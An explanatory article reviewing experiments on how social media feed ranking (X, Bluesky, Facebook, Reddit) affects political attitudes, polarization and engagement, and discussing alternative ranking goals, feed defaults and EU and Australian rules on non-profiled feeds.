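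### What the ranked feed contained

The browser extension also recorded the first 100 posts each user would see in both feeds. The language model Llama 3 then classified the posts by political leaning and type of account, and human reviewers checked some of its answers.

| Posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% | −58% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +27% |
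| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +22% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | +20% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | +3% |

The relative changes compare each person's two feeds, so they differ slightly from changes calculated from the average shares. Posts in the ranked feed also averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

X's ranking favoured conservative posts more than liberal ones, but the ranked feed still contained almost twice as many liberal posts. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, an audit from February 2023, similarly found that right-leaning accounts appeared in the ranked feed more often than their share of participants' follows would predict, and left-leaning accounts less often.

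The ranked feed changed the balance of political posts more for Democrats than for Republicans and independents, yet Democrats' opinions changed less. For Democrats, conservative posts made up 5.4% of political posts in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the ranked one. For Republicans and independents, the shares were 52.4% and 54.2%. If each extra conservative post were equally persuasive, Democrats' opinions should have changed more.

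One of the researchers, Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, offers an explanation in *Social Networks*, a T-invariant interview about the experiment. She argues that people are easiest to persuade when a message fits what they already half believe. The loss of news posts may also have mattered, because activists' claims might be more convincing with fewer news reports beside them. Zhuravskaya says the researchers would need to control a feed's ranking to separate this from the rightward shift.

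### How an old ranking could outlast the feed

Gauthier and colleagues propose that ranking has lasting effects because it changes whom people follow. Their argument has five steps:

1. The ranked feed shows people accounts they do not follow, including conservative activists.
2. Some people start following those accounts.
3. They keep following them after returning to a chronological feed.
4. The chronological feed therefore contains posts from accounts that people found through ranking.
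5. Those posts help to maintain the opinions that people formed while using the ranked feed.

Philine Widmer, another member of the team, told PsyPost (2026) that the researchers had expected some effect on attitudes but not one that was "so clearly one-directional". Because they had not predicted the asymmetry this argument explains, the argument needs support from other evidence.

**People see new accounts and follow some of them.** In the feed recordings, ranking brought in posts from unfollowed accounts and increased the share from activists on both sides. After the final survey, the researchers collected lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The switched group also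 followed more conservative activists, by 0.18 SD. Follows of liberal accounts and news outlets did not clearly change.

Ranking also gave liberal activists more exposure, yet people did not follow more of them. Zhuravskaya sees this as an indirect sign that right-wing posts were more engaging. But people may already have followed the liberal activists they liked, which would have left them fewer new ones to add. The follow lists cannot rule this out.

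There is less direct evidence that people keep following accounts they found through the ranked feed after ranking is turned off, because nobody in the experiment had it turned on and then off again. The researchers instead looked at people who had started on the ranked feed. After seven weeks, 10.0% of those who had switched to the chronological feed followed a conservative account, compared with 9.8% of those who had not switched. People evidently did not clear out the accounts they followed when ranking stopped. However, they had built up those lists over a much longer time and may have found many of the accounts without the ranked feed.

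Timothy Graham, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, writes that the new follows lasted "even after switching back to the chronological feed". That is a reasonable prediction, but the experiment did not track anyone who switched away from the chronological feed and then back. The researchers also collected each follow list only once, so they could not see which accounts individuals added or dropped.

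**The chronological feed changes as a result.** The extension recorded both feeds at the end of the experiment, whichever one a person had been using, so it showed what people whose ranking had been turned on would have seen if they had switched back that day. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. There was no such difference before the experiment.

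This difference is the strongest evidence for the argument, because differences between chronological feeds must come mostly from whom people follow. Its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 15.5 points. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and if they resembled the full sample, fewer than 150 of them had started on the chronological feed.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch to chronological order and illustrates the same dependence on earlier choices. The simulated users can see only the prominent accounts they have already reposted. Without ranking, they engage less on average but spread their attention more evenly among those accounts. The model treats existing connections as fixed, whereas the X experiment shows that ranking can help create them.

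**Posts from followed accounts maintain people's opinions.** Gauthier and colleagues did not test this step separately, but other researchers have directly changed which accounts people follow. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 election. They encouraged some to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and others to follow five creators who avoided politics. The most effective encouragement was a quiz every two weeks that paid $20 for correct answers about the creators' videos.

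Around the election, people who were paid to follow the progressive creators held policy views about 0.1 SD more liberal than those paid to follow the non-political ones. The effect on X was similar in size but in the opposite political direction. Participants also kept watching the progressive creators after the payments stopped, which supports the idea that people keep following accounts once they start. But the quizzes rewarded people for paying attention, and someone who follows an activist on X may scroll past most of the activist's posts.

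*Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* reports experiments in which X users were paid to unfollow such influencers. The users' feelings towards the opposing party improved by 23.5% compared with a control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. This shows that follows can influence political feelings on X, but not that they influence the opinions Gauthier and colleagues measured. X's ranking had no effect on feelings towards the parties.

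### How much can follows explain?

Too few people seem to have started following conservative accounts to explain the whole change in opinions. Turning ranking on raised the share of people following any conservative account by 3.7 percentage points. If only those people had changed their views, they would have had to move by an average of more than three standard deviations (0.12 ÷ 0.037) to produce the overall average effect of 0.12. Some people who already followed conservative accounts probably followed more, and the classification may have missed some conservative accounts. But posts in the ranked feed probably also influenced people directly, without their following any new accounts.

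Those posts disappear when ranking stops, so some of the effect should then fade unless opinions last without reinforcement, which they may well do. Someone who decides in August that crime is the country's most urgent problem can still think so in September without reading more about it. If opinions do last, turning ranking off would change little, even for someone who had followed nobody new. The university's summary says that the follows explain the asymmetry, but the paper says only that they help to explain it.

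### Are chronological users different people?

The asymmetry might instead reflect differences between the people in each experiment. Ranking was turned on only for people who had chosen the chronological feed, and turned off only for people who had not. Perhaps the first group reacts more strongly to any change in their feed. If so, turning ranking off might not have affected the second group even if the effects of ranking do not last.

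Chronological users were more likely than ranked users to have a degree (63% vs. 56%) and to use X for hard news (73% vs. 68%). They were also slightly older and used X more often.

Gauthier and colleagues used two tests to check whether such differences mattered. First, they gave some participants more weight so that the two groups' social and demographic profiles matched, and the asymmetry remained. Second, they used participants' characteristics to predict who would have chosen the chronological feed. Responses differed according to whether people had actually used the chronological feed, but not according to whether they were predicted to choose it.

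These tests make measured characteristics an unlikely explanation, but they cannot rule out unmeasured ones. For example, the researchers note that a desire for control might lead someone both to choose a chronological feed and to react differently to a ranked one. Someone who had avoided the ranked feed might also pay unusual attention to it at first because it was new.

The four groups' answers are consistent with ranking having already changed the attitudes of long-term users of the ranked feed, and with that change lasting. After seven weeks, people switched to the ranked feed resembled these long-term users. Anti-Zelensky sentiment, for example, was 40.9% among those who switched and 41.0% among the long-term users, compared with 33.4% among people who stayed on the chronological feed. But the long-term users had not been randomly assigned their original feed, so the similarity could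 be a coincidence.

A further experiment could separate these explanations by turning ranking on for a group of chronological users and, after seven weeks, turning it off for a random half. If the opinions of that half then stayed the same, unmeasured differences between chronological and ranked users could not be the reason, because everyone would have started in the same group. Asking some of that half to unfollow the accounts they had added would show whether those follows were responsible.

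### Why a null result can hide an effect

If ranking has lasting effects, turning it off is a poor way to measure them. Suppose ranking has shifted a person's attitudes by T, and a share r of that shift remains at the end of a study that turns ranking off. The study would then measure

effect of turning ranking off = −(1 − r) × T

If T is 0.12 SD, the result is −0.12 SD when none of the shift remains and 0 when all of it remains. The result is also 0 if ranking never had any effect (T = 0), so a study that only turns ranking off cannot distinguish an effect that fully persists from no effect.

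Meta's 2020 experiment found no significant effect on political attitudes, but its participants had used ranked feeds for years and may already have followed Pages or joined groups they had found through ranking. The result is therefore weaker evidence that ranking has no political effect than it first appears.

This does not show that Facebook's ranking had a hidden effect, because Meta's researchers did not turn ranking on for anyone who had been without it. Facebook's feed in 2020 also offered fewer unfamiliar accounts to follow than X's feed did in 2023. The X experiment found no change in affective polarization even when it turned ranking on, so the same finding in Meta's 2020 experiment needs no special explanation.

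Gauthier and colleagues also point to experiments in which people deactivated their Facebook accounts. In 2018, doing so reduced political polarization. Deactivation cuts people off from the accounts they follow, while a chronological feed does not, so the contrast fits their argument. But people who deactivate also lose their friends' posts, group discussions and everything else on the platform, and any of these losses might explain the difference.

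### Other platforms, and X since 2023

The direction of the effect may be specific to X in the United States in 2023. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that ranking for engagement could favour other political views elsewhere, depending on who posts and how users are connected. Zhuravskaya says the experiment cannot establish whether X deliberately favoured conservative posts or its algorithm ranked them higher because they hold attention. The algorithm's conservative lean may predate Elon Musk's takeover, since Huszár and colleagues found a similar lean in most of the countries they studied in 2020.

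How follows preserve an effect also depends on the platform. Follows matter little on TikTok, so any lasting influence there would have to come mainly through viewing history or changed opinions. Facebook and Instagram now recommend many more unfamiliar accounts than they did in 2020, so people have more opportunities to follow them. No comparable experiment shows what happens when those platforms turn ranking on.

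Even on X, the results apply best to regular users. People who rarely open the app would see less of either feed, and newcomers might respond differently because they do not yet follow anyone. The experiment lasted only seven weeks, so it cannot show whether the change in opinions would grow, level off or fade over several years.

Graham and Mark Andrejevic found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% after he endorsed Trump in July 2024, far more than for other prominent accounts, and that right-leaning accounts then gained more visibility than progressive ones. The endorsement came on the day of an assassination attempt against Trump, so their data do not show whether X changed its ranking or users' interests changed. In either case, findings about X's ranked feed in 2023 may not apply to later years.

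In July 2026, X began giving more weight to posts from users' mutual followers (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*). This could weaken the first step of the argument if it leaves less room for unfamiliar accounts. In October, Musk announced two more changes, which Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* describes as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. Nobody has repeated the experiment since these changes.

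## Feeds ranked for goals other than engagement

Switching to a chronological feed removes all of a platform's ranking, but a company could instead keep ranking posts and change the criteria. Researchers have tested feeds that give less weight to accounts that post very often, move hostile posts down, add news, or favour posts that people on different sides of a divide value (bridging-based ranking). Feeds could also be ranked by what users say they want to see. Testing such feeds helps separate the effects of ranking itself from the effects of ranking for engagement.

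### How a new aim changes a post's score

Imagine two posts about a housing law. One mocks the law's opponents, and the other explains a possible compromise. The software makes these predictions:

| | Mocking post | Compromise post |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement score | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Chance that a reader would call it hostile | 80% | 5% |
| Left-wing readers who would value it | 50% | 35% |
| Right-wing readers who would value it | 5% | 30% |
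| Author's posts that day | 20 | 1 |

Four simple rules turn these predictions into scores.

| Aim | Rule | Mocking post | Compromise post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Use the engagement score | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Limiting frequent posters | Halve the engagement score if the author posts more than ten times a day | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Less hostility | Subtract 0.3 × the chance of hostility from the engagement score | 0.16 | 0.235 |
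| Bridging | Use the lower of the two sides' approval | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The mocking post comes first only under engagement ranking, but each of the other rules depends on choices that can go wrong. The limit on frequent posters would also push down a weather service that issued 20 flood warnings in a day. The hostility rule's result depends on the size of the penalty. At a weight of 0.2 the two posts tie, and at lower weights the mocking post comes first again.

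The bridging rule uses the lower of the left's and right's approval figures because an average would favour one-sided posts. A post valued by 90% of the left and nobody on the right would average 45%, above the compromise post's 32.5%.

Software can add news to a feed without changing any post's score. If it reserves 15% of a 20-post feed for news, it inserts three news posts, and the other posts keep their order but move down.

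### Limiting extreme users on Bluesky

Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues could build all three feeds they compared. One was chronological, one ranked posts by predicted engagement, and one, which they called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of extreme users who post very often. They recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who were active on Bluesky, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Each participant had one randomly chosen feed for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week.

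The engagement-ranked feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. A second account from the university, Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), reports a 57.3% increase in political posts after the election. The figure of nearly 80% may therefore describe outrage alone, or the two accounts may rely on different ways of counting posts. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts contained political language. If the chronological feeds had a similar share, a 57.3% increase would raise it to almost 40%.

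The feeds also affected perceived social norms, meaning people's beliefs about what others think and find acceptable. Participants with the engagement-ranked feed overestimated how much people in their network disliked the other political side. They were also less accurate about how acceptable others found toxic posts, but the two accounts describe this error in opposite directions. Northwestern's release quotes Brady as saying that users "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts", which would mean they thought others were more tolerant than they were. Kellogg Insight reports that they thought others were less tolerant.

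Kellogg Insight's version is probably the right one. According to the release, the error went in a direction the researchers had not expected, and Brady's earlier work had suggested that charged posts make people think others are more accepting of extreme views. Brady's explanation also fits this version. He says toxic posts often attract angry replies, so someone who sees more of these posts also sees more people objecting.

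The engagement-ranked feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. Hardly anyone in the experiment reacted to toxic or moralised posts under any feed, which would make a change in behaviour hard to detect. When so few people react, a small group can also influence what everyone sees. If 1,000 people see a post and 30 of them argue underneath it, the software may show the post to thousands more because of those 30 replies, although 970 people ignored it.

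After the election, participants with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than those with the engagement-ranked feed. This does not show that they would have preferred it to a chronological feed, which also exposed people to less contentious content. The researchers also wrote the engagement ranking themselves. A large platform has far more data about each user and could probably build a more enjoyable ranking, so people might not enjoy the diversified feed more than the ranked feeds on X or Facebook.

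The accounts also differ on how the diversified feed worked. Northwestern University described software that limited very frequent posters and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Brady, however, told Kellogg Insight that the team was "not making any kind of top-down decision about content itself". If the software acted only on accounts, the fall in toxicity is evidence that a few very active users supply much of the toxicity, but if it acted directly on toxic posts, the fall shows only that the software worked as designed.

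Bluesky's users lean left, and the experiment covered an unusually tense two months. Limiting the same kind of account might make less difference on a calmer or more politically mixed platform.

### Moving hostile posts down on X

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly, whoever wrote them. A language model checked each political post in participants' X feeds for eight features:

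- hostility towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep a social distance from the other side
- biased judgement of politicised facts

A post with at least four of these counted as hostile. Before the researchers changed anything, such posts made up an average of 10.6% of what participants saw.

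The researchers ran two parallel experiments in the summer of 2024. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the participants' political views. Each change lasted a week, and each experiment had a control group with an unaltered feed.

| Compared with control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
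|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards, out of 100 | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% confidence interval for warmth | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Anger while using the feed, out of 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed, out of 100 | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The researchers compare a two-degree change in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in American affective polarization. The confidence intervals are wide, so the true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large as the estimates. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

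The two experiments changed warmth by similar amounts, although they changed exposure by different amounts. Moving hostile posts down removed about ten of every hundred posts a typical participant saw, while the other experiment added only two or three. The added posts may have been more hostile than average. They also matched participants' views, so they probably attacked the other party, whereas some of the posts that moved down would have attacked the participant's own. But the estimates are so imprecise that the effect per post may not have differed at all.

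The emotional effects appeared in short surveys inside the feed but not in the later survey, which suggests that they faded quickly. However, in the later survey, people had to recall how often they had felt each emotion while reading social media that week, which is harder than reporting how angry they feel now.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025), the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello argues that this finding challenges Meta's 2020 experiment, in which chronological feeds had no significant effect on polarization. Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the two results are compatible, because polarization often changes little when people see more or fewer posts from one side, but changes measurably when they see more or less animosity.

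The amounts of hostile content removed support Quattrociocchi's reading. On Facebook in 2020, the chronological feed removed only one or two uncivil posts in every hundred, while Piccardi and colleagues removed about ten hostile ones. Although the two studies defined hostility differently, the larger change could have an effect even if the smaller one did not. Piccardi and colleagues also recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and the average was 32%. Moving hostile posts down would make less difference to people who see little political content.

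### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether such effects last longer and extend beyond X. Stray and colleagues invited other researchers to propose rankings, and a panel of judges assessed the entries. The team tested three of the proposals and two rankings of its own on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election.

| Ranking | What it did | Effect on affective polarization |
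|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with constructive wording, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on groups | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took positions unusual for their side | Not significant |
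| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on politics and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news on topics that interested the user, from 95 outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 SD |

Of the first two rankings, Uprank Bridging uses only a post's average score for constructive qualities, while the other subtracts its average score for negative ones. For example, a post that tells a moving story about a family and then blames the other party for their suffering might average 0.6 for constructive qualities and 0.7 for negative ones. A dry explanation of the same policy might average 0.4 and 0.05. Uprank Bridging would put the moving post first. The other ranking would put the explanation first, because it scores 0.35 after the subtraction and the moving post scores −0.1.

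The overall fall was 0.027 SD, and the estimate for each ranking was also a fall. The differences between the rankings were too small for the experiment to detect, so the results do not show that adding news works better than, for example, Diverse Approval.

Participants felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own. Someone who began by rating the parties 75 and 25 might end at 74.3 and 25.8, narrowing the gap by 1.5 degrees, the average change. Whether liking one's own party less is an improvement depends on the reason. The 1.5 degrees are not directly comparable with the 2.11 degrees in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, because that experiment measured only warmth towards the other party.

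The rankings did not significantly change well-being, empathy between groups or support for political violence. News knowledge did not change either, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

With so many outcomes, some may pass a significance test by luck. If none of ten independent outcomes had changed, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one appearing significant at the 5% level. The fall in polarization was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. Luck is a less likely explanation because the researchers had designed four of the five rankings to reduce polarization, and earlier experiments had found effects of a similar size. For example, Levy (2021) asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the opposing political side, and polarization fell by 0.96 degrees.

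Shorter interventions, such as watching a video or talking to an opponent, narrow the gap by an average of 5.4 degrees, but the effect tends to wear off. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that a change of ranking can continue indefinitely. The experiment partly supports this, since the effect was still measurable after several months. It did not test whether people would stay less polarized once their normal feed returned.

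### Do these feeds reduce engagement?

The experiment's results for active time on desktop computers support the strong claim in that account's title for only one of the three platforms.

| Platform | Change in minutes per day | Change in seconds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.37 | −22 |
| Reddit | −0.20 | −12 |
| X | +0.32 | +19 |

Stafford notes that engagement fell on two of the three platforms, despite the headline. He adds that the average across platforms stayed constant, which is roughly right, since someone who used all three and changed by the average amount on each would spend 15 seconds less a day in total. But Facebook gains nothing when its users spend longer on X, so each company would look only at its own platform's result.

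The loss as a share of use depends on how long people normally stay. Twenty-two seconds is 3.7% of the time for someone who spends ten minutes a day on Facebook, but only 0.9% for someone who spends 40. A user would find a 1% loss hard to notice, but it might matter to a company that sells advertising against billions of hours of use. The true loss could be smaller than the measured one, because people who disliked the altered feed could open the ordinary one on their phones.

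Nobody knows why X was different. Stafford speculates that X's ranking had become so infuriating that participants found the alternatives a relief and stayed longer. The results for four of the rankings fit this idea, but those for Diverse Approval don't. It significantly reduced time on X, even though it replaced political posts with ones meant to appeal to both sides.

The rankings also made people's experience slightly worse. An index of positive experiences fell by 0.038 SD overall, by 0.068 SD with Add News and by 0.064 SD with Challenging Stereotypes. These two rankings added posts from accounts that participants did not follow, and the researchers suggest that these posts may have displaced others that people valued. News can also be depressing. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization by about as much as Add News without a significant fall in the index, so it is the more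 promising of the two for a company concerned about user satisfaction.

Evidence from Piccardi and colleagues' experiment is less clear. Their 2024 preprint reported no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. But according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the version published in *Science* in 2025 found that people with the less hostile feed spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* adds that they saw fewer posts but reacted to a slightly higher share of them. In the preprint, the share of posts they liked was slightly lower than in the control group, so the result for share of posts seems to depend on how the researchers analysed the data.

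These results suggest that ranking feeds for other goals can reduce use of a platform, but by much less than a chronological feed, which reduced time spent by about a fifth in Meta's 2020 experiment. The changes to the feed were also smaller than a switch to chronological order, and affected only desktop use. Use might fall more if a company applied them to phones.

Brady argues that platforms should weigh such losses against longer-term ones. He told Kellogg Insight that people have begun to use social media less, and that focusing on short-term engagement may soon bring "diminishing returns". The Bluesky experiment gives his argument some support because participants enjoyed the less toxic feed more, but enjoyment over eight weeks is only indirect evidence about long-term use.

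### Agreement and accuracy

A feed can bring people closer together without making them better informed. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024; second version 2026) compared rankings on both counts. About 500 Americans first upvoted, downvoted or passed on 72 short arguments about six topics. Roughly 1,000 others then gave their opinion on each topic, read three of the arguments, selected by one of five rules, and gave their opinion again.

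| Ranking | Arguments shown |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three |
| General engagement | Those with the most votes, up or down |
| Personalised engagement | Those with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side |
| Bridging | Those with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes |
| Intelligence-based | Those with the most upvotes from the other side and passes from the reader's own |

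The last rule aims to show people good arguments that their own side tends to overlook. Three of the topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. For these, the researchers measured whether people's views moved closer together. The other three were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record, and for these they measured accuracy:

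error = (outcome − average belief)²

The outcome is 100 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If it happened and the average belief rose from 50 to 60, the squared error would fall from 2,500 to 1,600.

To compare two rankings, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 participants from each and calculated how often one ranking's group improved more than the other's. A figure of 50% means no difference.

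| Compared with | How often bridging did better on agreement | How often intelligence-based ranking did better on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 67% |
| General engagement | 38% | 17% |
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% |
| Bridging | – | 57% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – |

Bridging produced more agreement than personalised engagement ranking, but less than showing people arguments at random. Forecasts were more accurate under intelligence-based ranking than under three of the alternatives, but much less accurate than under general engagement ranking. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* quotes Burton as saying that the intelligence-based rule beat "both random and engagement-based ranking", but the claim about engagement-based ranking is true only of the personalised version.

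Personalised engagement ranking did worst on both agreement and accuracy. General engagement ranking did much better, so the problem may be showing people what their own side likes rather than counting reactions. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together increased polarisation. This result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't show whether rewarding engagement or personalisation matters more.

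Participants rated the arguments chosen by personalised engagement ranking as more insightful than those in any other feed, and gave them the most upvotes. A platform that chose its feed using these ratings would have picked the ranking that left people least accurate. Satisfaction surveys are limited because readers cannot easily tell whether an argument that seems insightful has misled them.

The bridging rule's poor result may be partly due to its definition. A rule based only on balance would rank an argument with four upvotes from each side above one with 60 from liberals and 50 from conservatives, even though the second has far more support on both sides. Scoring each argument by the lower of its two upvote counts would reverse the order, with scores of 50 and 4.

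The accuracy results depend on only three forecasts, so a ranking could do well because its arguments happened to point towards the right outcomes. Each ranking had only about 200 participants, so the groups of 100 drawn from them overlapped heavily. Thousands of these groups do not provide as much evidence as thousands of experiments, so the researchers did not use ordinary significance tests. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* also stresses that the effects varied greatly by topic.

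Agreement is not always a good aim. Burton and colleagues give the example of people predicting how far the sea will rise by 2100. If everyone moves towards the same wrong answer, the group becomes less accurate even though its members agree more. A group whose members disagree can still be right on average if the high and low guesses cancel out.

### Who decides what counts as hostile or bridging?

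Each of these rankings depends on a judgement that many users might dispute. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, a post needed four of the eight features to count as hostile. A post that called for violence but showed only two other features would have stayed where it was. One that expressed dislike of the other party, distrust, a wish to avoid its supporters and a biased view of the facts would have moved down. Lowering the threshold would catch the first post, but also many ordinary political arguments.

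Some features on the list are matters of political opinion. A campaigner may oppose a deal between the parties because she thinks it would sacrifice people's rights, and this counts against her post. Piccardi and colleagues can point to evidence that people who saw more opposition to bipartisan cooperation felt colder towards the other party afterwards, but this does not prove that a platform should hide such posts. An accurate report of a politician's corruption might have the same effect.

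Software also has to detect the chosen qualities accurately. Stray and colleagues dropped a measure of nuance because it mostly detected long comments, and measures of profanity and sexual language because they flagged too many constructive posts. A platform that used such measures without checking them might rank long comments higher and posts with swearing lower when it meant to promote better conversation.

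"Bridging" has at least two meanings. In Diverse Approval, it described posts that both parties would value, whereas in Uprank Bridging it described constructive wording, regardless of who agreed. A polite essay that only one side liked would do well only under the second definition. "Quality" can also mean different things. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, gives Sill as an example of a quality-based feed. Sill shows people the news links shared most by the accounts they follow, so it measures quality by popularity within that group.

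Ranking posts by approval from across a divide also requires choosing which divide to bridge. The American experiments used either the two main parties or liberals and conservatives. A post about prison conditions might matter greatly to prisoners' families but interest few people in either party, so a feed that ranked posts by both parties' approval would place it low. In a country with six parties, or one divided mainly by religion or region, the same software would need different groups and might favour different posts.

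Stray and colleagues acknowledge that changing people's attitudes through a feed raises ethical questions. They say they aim to make conflict constructive rather than remove it. Keeping engagement ranking does not avoid the problem, because it also affects attitudes and reflects a choice about what to reward. But a company that ranks to reduce polarization influences politics on purpose rather than as a side effect, and users may reasonably want to know about this or to refuse it.

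One approach is to let users decide how their feeds are ranked. In Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025), Michael Bernstein, who led the experiment on X, presents its software as a way to give people power over their own feeds. Chan and colleagues describe a system, built by Kolluri and colleagues, that lets users reorder posts by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, open-source software that will offer alternative feeds to users of Bluesky and related apps.

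Letting users choose their feed largely answers the objection that someone else is steering their opinions, but it may also weaken the effect, because people who choose a less hostile feed probably already dislike hostility, while the most hostile users may keep the feed that suits them. Burton and colleagues suggest that regulation may be necessary if companies will not adopt alternatives that threaten their business. Regulation would give governments some say over which political posts people see, and a rule written to reduce hostility could also lower the ranking of harsh criticism of the government that wrote it.

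## Defaults, opt-outs and what happens when everyone switches

A right to choose a feed is of little use if the option is hard to find or the app soon resets it. A platform can offer a chronological feed somewhere in the app, save the user's choice so that the app still opens on that feed the next day, or make it the default, which people get without doing anything. It can also set no default and ask every user to pick a feed before continuing, which is known as forced choice.

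### What low uptake shows

In the 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, 24% of participants were already using the chronological feed, although X's default was the ranked one. In Wang and colleagues' study later that year, 43% saw posts from both timelines in a week of normal use. Measured uptake therefore depends partly on whether researchers count only people who mainly use the chronological feed or everyone who opens it.

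Neither figure is the share of people who prefer a chronological feed. Suppose 1,000 users have the preferences that Americans gave YouGov in 2026, so 460 prefer a chronological feed, 260 prefer a ranked one and 280 have no preference. Suppose also that half of those who prefer the other feed to their default switch to it. If users must choose a feed, assume that everyone with a preference follows it and the rest split evenly.

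| Default | Users who end up with the chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Ranked | 230 |
| None (forced choice) | 600 |
| Chronological | 870 |

The first figure is close to the 24% on X, but that may be a coincidence, because the poll covered Americans in general and came three years later. The example still shows that the same preferences can produce an uptake of 23% or 87%. If a platform made the chronological feed the default and most people kept it, that would be equally weak evidence that they liked it.

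Uptake is even harder to interpret when an app doesn't save the user's choice of feed between visits. Someone who opens such an app six times a day has to select the chronological feed 42 times a week. If she remembers two times in three, a third of her visits will be to a feed she doesn't want, and the platform's records will suggest that she likes both.

Years with a ranked default can also make the chronological feed worse. A person who has relied on recommended posts may follow only a few accounts, so the chronological feed looks nearly empty when he tries it. He may switch back for that reason, even if he would have preferred a chronological feed of accounts he had chosen over several years.

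Low uptake would be better evidence of a preference if the option were easy to find, the app remembered it, and people had used both feeds long enough to compare them.

### The European rule and the Dutch case

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer an option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. A platform that offers this option for its main feed must therefore also offer one for a separate video tab. The act defines profiling as EU data protection law does, as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their interests or behaviour.

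The article doesn't require the option to be chronological, and it lets platforms keep a profiled feed as the default. Article 27 requires platforms to let users change their choice at any time, from the part of the app where the feed appears. Article 25 bans designs that manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to choose freely.

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta under these rules for not preserving users' choice of feed. Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but returned users to the ranked feed when they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled in preliminary proceedings that this was a prohibited "dark pattern", a design that steers people away from a free choice. It ordered Meta to make the option easy for Dutch users to reach and to keep it on once selected, with a penalty of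 €100,000 a day, up to €5 million, for failing to comply. Meta said it would appeal.

The ruling was about remembering a user's choice and did not change the ranked default. The European Commission has gone a little further for children by asking platforms, in its guidelines on protecting minors, to assess whether the option without profiling should be the default (*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*).

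### Australia's My Feed, My Way

The Australian government announced its plan in September 2026 (Prime Minister of Australia, *My feed, My Way*, 2026). Platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose their default feed. Users could opt in to personalised recommendations, or opt out and see posts from the friends and creators they follow. Communications minister Anika Wells said the choice was for people over 16 and that platforms would have to respect it.

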